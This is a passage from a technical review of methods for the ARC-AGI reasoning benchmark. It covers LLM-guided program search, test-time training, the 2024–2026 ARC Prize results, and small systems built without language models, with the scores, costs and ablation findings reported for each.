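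Jeremy Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024) describes a similar search, which he began after reading Greenblatt's post. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote many Python functions for each puzzle. The system scored them on the demonstrations and returned the best ones to the model for revision over several generations. ARC Prize reported that the system scored 53.6%, compared with 14% for the same model on its own.

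In 2025 Berman replaced the Python programs with plain English instructions (*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*). Some ARC-AGI-2 rules fit in five English bullet points but take dozens of lines of Python, according to VoiceRank's summary of an interview with him. Unlike Python, English instructions can't be executed exactly, so a reasoning model has to follow them on each demonstration and may make mistakes. The system scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-2 and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1. It also used a stronger model, xAI's Grok 4, so the gain over 2024 can't all be credited to English.

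The same year, Eric Pang built a system that kept Python and borrowed DreamCoder's main idea, but used an LLM in place of the small network. As it works, it saves useful pieces of program in a library and uses them to write later programs. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, nearly the same as Berman's English version, for less than a third of the cost.

Moghe and Chin, who collected the costs below, aimed for a cheap system. They ran DeepSeek V3.2, a model with downloadable weights, with its reasoning mode switched off on the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

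| System | What the LLM does | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Writes thousands of Python programs | 43% | about $400 |
| Berman, 2024 | Writes and revises Python programs | 53.6% | about $29 |
| Berman, 2025 | Writes and revises English instructions | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang, 2025 | Writes Python with a growing library | 77.1% | about $2.56 |
| Moghe and Chin, 2026 | Describes patterns first, then writes Python | 67.25% (public puzzles) | $0.62 |

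DeepSeek V3.2 solved 15.5% of the puzzles in one attempt. Moghe and Chin raised the score to 57.5% by having several copies of the model describe the pattern in words before another copy turned the descriptions into a program. Letting the program-writing copy request new descriptions when its hypothesis kept failing added almost 10 points. But removing the step that showed the model its wrong outputs and asked for corrections lowered the score by only 0.75 points. This may be a problem for evolutionary search, because revision repairs a program that has the right idea, while a program with the wrong idea may need to be abandoned.

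Most of these scores were records when announced, but none would be now. Berman wrote that o3-preview beat his 2024 result two weeks later. Chollet and colleagues report that a revision harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $31 a puzzle. At that time, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5, without a harness, at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. Reasoning models have since passed 90% on that test, and on ARC-AGI-1 the lowest setting of Claude Opus 4.8 beats Moghe and Chin's system at about the same price. Reasoning training has since given stronger models much of what an outside search added to weaker ones.

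### Training the guide on its own search

None of these systems change the LLM's weights, so p for a fresh attempt never improves. SOAR, the system in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), trains the LLM on the programs it wrote during the search.

Most of those programs are wrong, so training only on the correct ones would leave nearly all of them unused. SOAR also trains on failed programs, by treating each one as the solution to a different puzzle. Suppose that, for the made-up puzzle, the model writes a program that turns the grey shape red whatever the colour of the odd cell. The program fails the puzzle, but running it on the same inputs produces new outputs, and it solves the new puzzle made of those inputs and outputs. SOAR used up to 50 programs per training puzzle in this way, half from the best attempts and half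 from the worst. With a model of 14 billion weights, training on this mixture raised the share of training puzzles solved with 3,000 samples from 29.3% to 36.5%, compared with 34.7% when training only on the correct programs.

SOAR alternates between searching and training for several rounds. The table gives the share of the 400 public test puzzles solved by the smallest and largest of its five models.

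| Method | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 6,000 attempts | 5.6% | 19.75% |
| 3,000 attempts and 3,000 revisions | 14.25% | 26.25% |
| The same search after SOAR's training | 36.25% | 45.5% |

Revision helped these weak models much more than it helped Moghe and Chin's system, perhaps because their first attempts were so poor. The search of the untrained 7B model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts, by which point the remaining puzzles probably had a p close to zero. Training raised that limit. Pooling the programs of all five models brought the total to 52%. The final figures include two rounds of training on the test puzzles' own demonstrations, which added 3 to 5 points. These rounds take a lot of computation, since each needs 6,000 programs per puzzle, and the gains shrank from round to round.

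Pourcel and colleagues suggest that the same training could improve FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that apply evolutionary search to problems other than puzzles and keep their LLMs fixed. In both, an LLM revises programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, found larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. These problems suit program search better than ARC does. The evaluator measures exactly what the researchers want, so a high-scoring program can't turn out to follow the wrong rule, and a slightly better program gets a slightly better score. The search can also run for as long as the result justifies, whereas a puzzle-solver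 has to be quick.

### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

An LLM can also write the output grid directly, without a program. Li and colleagues call this "transduction" and use "induction" for writing a program. Earlier researchers disagreed about which was better, but their systems usually differed in other ways too. So Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same artificial puzzles, one to write the program and the other to write the output grid. To make the puzzles, they wrote solutions to 100 ARC training puzzles by hand and had OpenAI models remix them into 100,000 new ones.

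In one comparison, the induction model solved 18.8% of the validation puzzles and the transduction model solved 15.3%. A combined system solved 26.5% by using the induction model's program when one fitted the demonstrations and the transduction model's direct answer otherwise. So at most 7.5% of the puzzles can have been solved by both models, less than half of what either solved. Luck doesn't explain this small overlap, because models of the same kind kept solving the same puzzles when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

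To find out how the two differed, they used another set of puzzles, sorted by concept. Induction did best on counting. A program counts 17 objects as reliably as 3, while a network that writes the answer cell by cell can miscount. Transduction did best on judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A person sees this at once, but a programmer has to choose a definition, which may fail on a slightly ragged shape. Programs also did better when a puzzle combined several concepts, since a program can apply one operation to the result of another without losing accuracy.

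With more training data, up to 20,000 programs per puzzle for induction, and some retraining of the transduction model on each puzzle, induction reached 38%, transduction 43%, and the two together 56.75%. The average person in the comparison study scored 60.2%, and the best 97.8%. The two methods also need different amounts of computing. On the competition's hidden puzzles, where the rules limited induction to a few hundred programs, it scored 4% and transduction scored 18%.

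Li and colleagues point out that the difference should vanish in theory, because a large enough network with unlimited training could learn to imitate any program. In practice, they don't think better program search or more data for the direct method would be enough. They recommend programs whose basic operations are neural networks, so that one step might classify something as "more horizontal than vertical" and the next might count exactly.

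### Ndea's bet

Chollet and Knoop based a company on a similar diagnosis. In their October 2024 talk, Chollet distinguished two kinds of abstraction. One compares things by how close they are, as people do when they recognise a face. The other looks for an exact match of structure, as a programmer does when noticing that two functions do the same job. He thought transformers were excellent at the first and poor at the second. His example of combining them was chess, where a player uses intuition to pick a few options and then calculates those exactly. He wanted a neural network to supply the intuition in a program search by learning a kind of map on which programs that do similar things lie close together.

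Three months later, Chollet and Knoop launched Ndea to pursue this. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* (2025) reports that they considered program synthesis and deep learning equally important, and thought program synthesis was about where deep learning had been in 2012. Chollet saw "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, lists a team of 15.

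Chollet's proposals have since become more radical. In 2024 he wanted a neural network to guide the search for programs, and he now also wants short programs to do the job that networks do. In a March 2026 talk, according to Summify's summary, he proposed rebuilding machine learning on short symbolic models and replacing gradient descent with a method called "symbolic descent".

In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Clément Bonnet of Ndea, and colleagues (April 2026) stay closer to the original plan. They built a neural network that learns its own DSL. One part of the network reads the examples and writes a short sequence of learned symbols. Another part carries out the symbols one at a time, changing the input a little at each step. The symbols have no preset meanings, and a penalty on using many different symbols pushes the network to reuse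 a few. Because every step is a smooth calculation, the system can improve its first guess at a new program by gradient descent, instead of trying one discrete change after another as an ordinary search would.

One test resembled the Caesar cipher that Chollet had used against LLMs. The researchers trained networks to shift a sequence by one to five places and tested them on shifts of six to ten. An ordinary network learning from examples in its context got every familiar shift right and every new one wrong, as did the new system when it used only its first guess. With the gradient search, the new system did well on the longer shifts, since a shift of seven, for example, can be a shift of five followed by a shift of two. The tests used short sequences and simple list operations instead of ARC puzzles, so this is small-scale evidence for the principle.

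In the 2024 talk, Knoop expected the solution to ARC to come from an outsider and not from "a commercial lab training massive models", and Chollet expected it to be built directly on guided program search. Instead, the models that passed 90% came from large commercial labs. Chollet can fairly reply that the goal was efficiency, and that a solver that needs a model trained on most of the internet has not met that goal.

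A more basic objection to Ndea's plan is that many tasks have no exact rule to find. Li and colleagues say that their method works best where code can describe the rule, as in extracting data from web pages or modelling how a physical system behaves. Nobody can write down input-output pairs that a program for comforting a friend or judging an essay must reproduce. Reasoning models have a related weakness, because reinforcement learning also needs answers that a computer can mark. But a reasoning model can still use what it learned from text when no such check exists, while a program search can't start without one.

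One answer is to allow neural networks inside the programs. Swarat Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* treats this combination as normal for the field, and Chollet recommended it in 2024 as one of two directions. A program could then use a network to judge an essay's tone and keep exact control over everything else. If Ndea wants to replace the networks as well, it will have to find short symbolic programs for perception and judgement, the areas where hand-written rules have always done worst.

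## Must a system retrain itself on each new task?

Most of the program-writing systems keep the language model's weights fixed while they work on a puzzle. SOAR is an exception, because its last step is to train on the test puzzles' demonstrations. Other teams have built their whole system around this step, updating a model's weights on the examples of one task, having it answer, and then discarding the update. This technique, test-time training, most directly addresses Chollet's complaint that a model with frozen weights learns nothing on the fly, and it produced the top scores in the ARC Prize competitions of 2024 and 2025. But models that keep their weights fixed and reason at length have since passed 90% on the same kinds of puzzle, so solving them doesn't require retraining.

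### Turning two examples into eight thousand

The system trains on a puzzle's demonstrations, because the test input has no answer to train on. It hides the output of one demonstration at a time. In the made-up puzzle with the grey shape, which has two demonstrations, the system shows the model the first one complete and asks for the output of the second, then swaps them. A puzzle with four demonstrations gives four exercises, each with three complete examples. Researchers call these leave-one-out tasks.

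Two exercises are far too few to retrain on, so the system makes altered copies. It can rotate or mirror all the grids of an exercise in eight ways, counting the one that changes nothing. It can also swap the colours. If black stays as the background, grey, red and green can become any three of the nine remaining colours, which gives 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 versions. Together, these changes turn the two exercises into 2 × 8 × 504 = 8,064 exercises.

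Training on the copies penalises wrong rules, though the copies add no evidence about the puzzle. A model that has only learned to paint things red or green will fail on at least seven copies in nine. The rule "use the colour in the top row" also fails, because the odd cell is in the bottom row of the upside-down copies. A single rule covers all the copies only if it refers to the odd cell wherever it is. The engineers assume that a puzzle's logic stays the same when the puzzle is turned or recoloured, and this assumption is itself prior knowledge. Turning can also make a puzzle harder. If shapes fall downwards in the original, they move sideways in some of the copies, and the model has to read the direction from the complete examples each time.

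Next, the system trains the model on the exercises with the usual next-token penalty, applied to the answer grids. It normally freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two smaller tables, one 4,000 by r and the other r by 4,000. If r is 256, the two smaller tables hold about 2 million numbers in total. Their product starts at zero, so the model starts each puzzle unchanged.

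The model then writes an output grid for the real test input. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a system, built by a team called the ARChitects, that searches depth-first through possible grids and abandons any whose probability drops below a cut-off. The probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, so a cut-off of 10%, for example, leaves at most ten candidates.

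The system chooses among the candidates by turning and recolouring the test puzzle together with each one, then checking what probability the model gives the candidate in each version. Suppose candidate A gets 60%, 50% and 1% in three versions, and candidate B gets 30% in all three. A has the higher average, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.3% for A and 2.7% for B. Multiplying is the better test if the right answer should get a reasonable probability in every version. The ARChitects called their method a "product of experts", the usual name for combining predictions this way. A simpler system can count how often each answer ranks first.

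Finally, the system submits its two best answers and deletes the added weights, so what it learned on one puzzle doesn't help it with later ones.

### What a weight update could add

In-context learning is limited by what was useful during training, which is why Feder and Urbanke's network never adjusted to the shuffled labels. Weight updates don't share this limit, because each one raises the probability of the answer in the exercise, however low it was before. Further training on the shuffled sequences should therefore eventually have taught that network the new table.

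Retraining also gives the model more computation than the single pass that precedes a direct answer, because the model makes many passes over variations of the same puzzle and stores the results in its weights. Chollet and colleagues describe those weights as a solver program for one task. Nobody can read this program, though, and the demonstrations are no longer a fair test of it because the model has trained on their answers. The demonstrations are still a fair test of Python programs that a model writes without such training.

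The direct test of retraining on each task is to run the same model with and without it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on altered leave-one-out tasks improves accuracy on ARC. The numbers from the competitions are larger but harder to interpret, because each team changed many things at once.

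### The competitions of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 competition offered $600,000 for passing 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and over 1,430 teams entered. MindsAI scored 55.5%, and the ARChitects had the best open-source system, with 53.5%. Vahdati and colleagues report that scores on the test had stayed below 20% until that year, and attribute the ARChitects' jump to test-time training. The ARChitects used a language model they had already fine-tuned to write grids as text.

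In 2025 the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, and scores dropped. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03% at a computing cost of $0.20 a puzzle. It followed the ARChitects' 2024 design, with a model of at most 4 billion weights. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, after switching to a masked-diffusion model, which starts from a grid of blanks and fills them in. Theirs could also go back and improve its guesses. MindsAI was third with 12.64%.

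Chollet and colleagues say that test-time training is "responsible for" the top scores of both years. A comparison with Trelis's 2025 result also suggests this. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes Trelis's roughly three months of work on having models write programs for ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67%. But the top three teams of 2025 all worked on test-time training, so it can't explain why NVARC, whose approach was most distinctive in its training data, scored nearly twice as much as MindsAI.

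### Was the work done beforehand?

Before the contest, NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples made by altering a large collection of mostly synthetic puzzles. The model resembles the drilled program that scored so low on Chollet's measure. NVIDIA partly concedes this, writing that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" and did not have to carry out a full program search. Vahdati and colleagues go further, taking the need for hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples as confirmation that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound".

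If practice in bulk were the whole explanation, more of it should help. Nguyen and Trinh tested this by building 12,000 rules as small programs, each of which behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of test grids. They made 95,993 puzzles from these rules. Each puzzle's demonstrations had to rule out the most similar competing rules and defeat 12 shortcuts, such as copying a demonstration's output.

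Researchers took NVARC's released model, which retrains itself on every puzzle, and trained it further before testing it on hidden puzzles. The released model averaged 28.96%. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised this to 31.72%. A version trained on the real tasks and all 95,993 synthetic ones scored 28.61%, so the synthetic puzzles appear to have cancelled the gain. Scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the exact differences are uncertain, but no version trained with synthetic puzzles beat the one trained only on real tasks.

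One possible reason is that the synthetic puzzles were unlike the real ones. In ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, the output grid has the same shape as the input in about 70% of pairs, compared with 10% in the synthetic set. The synthetic inputs were also twice as large, and each had a colour key in its border. Another possible reason is that the model had already learned what it could from NVARC's millions of samples. Either way, the result does not support the idea that the model comes to the test puzzles unprepared. A small number of human-made puzzles helped most, perhaps because they taught the model what kinds of rule human puzzle designers tend to choose. That is also prior knowledge, of a kind that a test of unfamiliar problems would ideally not reward.

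### Ninety-one per cent on four graphics cards

Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 ARC Prize. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, competing as Fields Model with a system that Simon Frieder helped develop. The company Tufa Labs came second. Average test-takers scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Vahdati and colleagues, although panels of people solved all of them.

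Each system had twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles on four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards with no internet access, or 12 minutes on one card per puzzle. The best system under the same budget a year earlier scored 24.03%, so better hardware does not explain the improvement. Vahdati and colleagues had interpreted the fall in scores between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of a fundamental limit on combining known operations in new ways, which now looks wrong. Chollet and colleagues were closer in January, when they judged that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85%. The contest machine cost about $0.20 a puzzle in 2025. If that is still roughly the price, Chen's system is cheap to run, though this excludes the cost of preparing it.

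Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not say how much each contributed to the winner's score. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments give a more detailed breakdown, although for systems that scored lower. They ran 189 tests on 120 hidden puzzles under the contest's limits, using three models with downloadable weights. Their main results follow.

| Model | How it adapts to a puzzle | Score |
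|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion weights, as released | Retrains on the demonstrations | 28.96% |
| The same, after training on 1,920 real tasks and with better scheduling | Retrains on the demonstrations | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first set-up | Reasons at length | 26.81% |
| The same, after training on its own correct solutions and with a new procedure | Reasons at length, then checks a program | 44.03% |
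| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reduced to fit the memory | Reasons at length, with a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |

Most of the 17-point gain of Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion weights, came from how Nguyen and Trinh ran it. The four cards generate about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million in twelve hours. The 240 puzzles have about 340 test inputs in all, which leaves around 62,000 tokens for each. That is enough for one long attempt but not two, so the new procedure starts a long first attempt on every input before any second attempt. The software also forces an answer when the thinking reaches a limit, though such answers are rarely right. After each answer, the model writes a Python program, and the system runs it on the demonstrations. If the program passes, its output makes a good second try. With this procedure the model scored slightly above the 42.4% that ARC Prize had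 measured for the original model without a time limit, so the procedure mostly let the model use abilities it already had.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains hundreds of small networks and sends each token to a few of them, so the model uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion weights for each token. The whole model barely fitted on the cards and left little memory for working on several puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh cut the number of small networks per layer from 512 to 296 by removing those that mattered least for ARC and for writing programs. Together with other savings, this made room for 3.6 times as many tokens in memory.

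A better starting model, along with the engineering to fit it into the budget, therefore raised scores more than either retraining or synthetic data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the models differ in size as well as in how they adapt. Retraining looks effective given the size of the model that used it. A model with 4 billion weights that retrained on each puzzle slightly outscored the first set-up of a reasoning model nearly seven times larger. None of these systems came near 85%, so we can't use them to explain how Chen's system reached that score.

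Program search added less than it first appears. Case and Danger combined their program-search solver, which has no neural network, with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They present this as evidence that the two kinds of system are better together. The solver added almost no running time, since it gets through all 240 puzzles in under five minutes. But NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's tests, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs, so it could sometimes score 31.5% alone.

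The commercial models show that retraining is not necessary for these puzzles. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November with weights that stay the same from one puzzle to the next. Small networks that learn on the puzzles, without a pretrained language model, are also improving, so a system need not start from an LLM either. Retraining lets a small model adapt with little compute when it can't reason well in text.

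ARC puzzles are also an easy case for frozen weights. Even the longest puzzle in Nguyen and Trinh's synthetic collection takes only about 11,000 tokens, so a model can keep all the evidence in its context and reread it as needed. Someone learning a trade or a new language takes in far more. A model with frozen weights can learn that much only if something outside the weights stores what it has learned.

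## How far do systems without a language model get?

If a language model is the right base for fluid intelligence, systems built without one should do clearly worse on unfamiliar problems. Since 2025 several teams have tried ARC without one, and their results are a rough control experiment. Their systems can work out many new rules without any training on text, often very cheaply. But on the harder puzzles they are still far behind systems that use a language model, and their designers have built in a good deal of knowledge about grid puzzles.

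### Rules as short descriptions

Two of these systems start from the idea behind Solomonoff's predictor, that the best explanation of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this practical by measuring description length as the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes.

The made-up puzzle with the grey shape has two demonstration outputs of 16 cells each. Specifying one of ten colours for a cell takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so copying out both grids takes about 106 bits. In a language of 100 operations, each step of a program takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. A two-step program could find the odd colour and paint the grey shape with it, but the odd cell would remain, leaving one wrong cell in each grid. Each correction takes 4 bits to identify the wrong cell among the 16 and 3.3 bits to give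 its proper colour.

| Description of the two outputs | Bits for the rule | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out every cell | 0 | 106 | 106 |
| Find the odd colour, paint the grey shape | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| The same, then turn the odd cell black | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The third step is worth including because it adds 6.6 bits and saves about 15. Each further demonstration would add 7 bits of corrections to the two-step program and none to the three-step program.

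AlexNot, the solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network, searches for programs that compress the demonstrations in this sense. It uses an evolutionary search guided by hand-made pattern matchers for core knowledge, such as movement and counting. A person can read every program it finds. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035.

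AlexNot's score is better than it may look, because ARC-AGI-2's designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the program search that won the 2020 competition scored 17.0% on the first version of the test and 1.6% on the second. The comparison favours AlexNot somewhat, because it was scored on public puzzles, which anyone can study while designing a solver, whereas the older search was scored on hidden ones.

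AlexNot added little to NVARC when Case and Danger combined the two. If AlexNot solved 13% of the hidden puzzles, as it did of the public ones, and its successes were unrelated to NVARC's, the pair would reach about 38%. They scored 31.53%, less than 3 points above NVARC's average alone. So either the two systems mostly solve the same puzzles, or AlexNot does worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones, or the combination lost some of NVARC's answers, since a solver may submit only two. Li and colleagues provide better evidence for mixing methods. They trained one model to write programs and another to draw grids, and the puzzles the two solved overlapped little.

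### A network trained on one puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle to a neural network. Searching through programs is awkward because changing one operation can change everything the program does. The paper's system, CompressARC, avoids this by using fixed code, a small network that turns input numbers into all of a puzzle's grids. This leaves only the input numbers and the network's 76,000 weights to describe.

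Stating a number more precisely takes more bits, about 10 to specify it to within one part in 1,000 but only 1 to within one part in 2. CompressARC's loss combines an estimate of the bits needed for its numbers with the bits needed for the cells that the network gets wrong. Both change smoothly with the numbers, so gradient descent can shorten the description a little at a time. The puzzle doesn't include the answer to the test input, so the loss includes no bits for it, and the network's answer is whatever its short description of the other grids produces.

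For each puzzle, the network starts with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It uses no other puzzles, not even the public training set. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34% of the easier training puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it reached 4%, and *ARC-AGI-2* advises against treating scores below 5% as meaningful. The ARC-AGI-1 result is hard to explain as retrieval, because the system has no stored examples. Liao and Gu did build in some assumptions, designing the network to treat all colours alike and to treat a rotated or mirrored grid like the original.

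### Refining a draft

In June 2025, a much larger network, with 27 million weights, attracted millions of views online. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) reported that it learned ARC puzzles, Sudoku and mazes from about 1,000 examples each. The paper attributed this success to a brain-inspired design in which a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module update a shared internal state. After each burst of updates, the model produces a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it uses the draft as input to the next burst.

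ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* checked the claim of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. On hidden puzzles the model scored 32%, at $1.48 a puzzle, and on ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%. The team then changed one part of the system at a time:

- It replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and the score stayed within about 5 points.
- It varied the number of bursts during training. Going from one to two added 13 points, and eight bursts doubled the score of one.
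- It trained a model with up to 16 bursts and then allowed it only one when answering. This model still scored over 15 points more than one trained with a single burst, so most of the benefit of refinement came during training.
- It trained on the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, leaving out the 560 other puzzles in the original mix. The score fell only to 31%.

Unusually, the model never sees a puzzle's demonstrations when it answers. It receives only the test input and a code number for the puzzle, and it must learn during training which rule belongs to which number. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose code number was absent from training. The training set includes the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations but not the answers to their test inputs. ARC Prize concluded that the method is close to CompressARC's, since gradient descent writes each puzzle's rule into the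 weights. The figure of "about 1,000 examples" also understates the training data, which contained up to 1,000 rotated or recoloured versions of each of 960 puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests, 300 versions of each puzzle worked nearly as well.

A network that refines its answer by repeatedly updating its own state may reach a fixed point, a state that further updates leave unchanged. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that a puzzle can have several fixed points and that some are wrong answers. The model usually settles on the first one it reaches, generally the one nearest its starting state, and the paper calls this guessing.

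If the brain-like hierarchy adds little, a simpler network should do as well. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built one with two layers and 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It stores the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a scratchpad z as lists of numbers. It updates z several times from x, y and the old z, then updates y from z, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than some well-known reasoning models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes TRM's performance mainly to the puzzle code numbers and heavy computation at test time, and little of it to deep internal reasoning.

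Small networks can still take a long time to train. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) calculated that TRM's published training takes about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, while the ARC Prize contest's time limit allows about 15,000 steps of 384, or 1% as many examples. The obvious remedy is to train on public puzzles beforehand and only fine-tune during the contest, which makes the method more like those of teams that start from a language model.

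More training has helped, but not enough to close the gap to the leaders. Trelis's *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after twice as many passes through a larger training set. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with the original amount of training, and cites a related model with a deeper network that scored 53.8% and 16.0%.

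### Transformers that have seen only grids

Other teams kept the network design behind LLMs but removed the language, which makes a cleaner control because the main thing missing is the text. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-weight transformer that predicts an answer grid one cell at a time, as an LLM predicts words. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for markers such as the end of a row. Each token also carries its row, column and grid number, so the network doesn't have to infer from a string of digits which cells are neighbours.

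The team trained it from random weights on altered copies of ARC puzzles, including the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles. Making it predict four tokens ahead instead of the usual one raised its score from about 70% to 76%. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Eight such models together reached about 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, one model scored about 17% and the eight together about 22%.

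A model of similar size has done better than Cognizant's. Faisal reports that a model of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest, but does not describe its design. This score is more reliable than one on the published set because the leaderboard uses hidden puzzles. The table also includes GPT-6.2, which reasons in text, for comparison.

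| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | none | not given | 13.33% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 32% (hidden puzzles) | 2% (hidden puzzles) |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| Contest entry trained from scratch | 76 million | not given | 35.69% (hidden puzzles) |
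| GPT-6.2 | not published | 98.5% (hidden puzzles) | 95.8% (hidden puzzles) |

The 76-million-weight model would have won the 2025 contest, where NVARC scored 24.03% with a language model some fifty times larger. So language training isn't necessary for a score that no contestant reached a year earlier. The remaining 60-point gap to GPT-6.2 is harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles chain several steps, which favors a model that can write out and revise a hypothesis over one that outputs only a single answer grid. But GPT-6.2 also had vastly more money and computing power behind it, and it may have trained on similar puzzles.

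Language models also helped to develop some of the systems that don't contain one. Case and Danger acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude models helped with AlexNot's code and research. The company Pathway trained the 150-million-weight network described in *BDH-CQ* (2026) partly on Li and colleagues' collection of puzzles, which OpenAI models had helped to write.

### LeCun's alternative

The systems so far were all built for grids. LeCun wants to replace LLMs with a system that learns about the world in general, mainly from video. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, outlines one called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns an observation, such as a few frames of video, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the predictor, takes the embedding of the visible part and predicts the embedding of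 a hidden or later part. The loss is the distance between this prediction and the embedding the encoder computes from the actual hidden or later part.

A model that predicts pixels has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA predicts embeddings, so its encoder can discard the leaves and keep the approaching car. But the encoder can also discard all information by giving every observation the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but uninformative. To prevent this collapse, designers compute the target embedding with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or add a penalty when embeddings vary too little.

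For planning, the predictor also takes an action as input. The system encodes the current view and a picture of the goal, tries many action sequences in the predictor, and picks the one whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. It carries out the first action, looks again, and makes a new plan. It never generates a picture of the future, which saves a lot of computation.

The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of video, and its action predictor needed only another 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of those recordings then picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65% to 80%, though people had to provide pictures of the goal and the intermediate stages. Transferring a skill to new places this way is a real achievement,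 but it is weak evidence about fluid intelligence because moving a cup doesn't require discovering an unfamiliar rule. The system also needed so little robot data only after the encoder's extensive video training, so on Chollet's measure a JEPA has the same problem as an LLM, a very large store of prior knowledge.

### Cheap, but narrow

Specialised systems look far cheaper to run than language models. *BDH-CQ* reports 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using about 0.85 seconds of graphics-processor time on each. Some of the paper's co-authors, from Bielik and New York University, reproduced the score in an audit without access to the model's weights. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* puts the cost at $0.0007 a puzzle, compared with $0.50 to $0.60 for the language models that score 97–98%. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the hobbyist blogger mvakde trained a small transformer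 from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming card.

BDH-CQ's cost advantage shrinks when the scores are similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at a low setting, scores 34.2% for $0.008, only about eleven times the price of BDH-CQ. Even this comparison favors BDH-CQ, because its figure covers only hardware time, while OpenAI's is a selling price. Luna can also translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet, which BDH-CQ cannot. Cognizant's four hours cover both training and answering, whereas an LLM's developer spreads a very large training cost over every question users ask.

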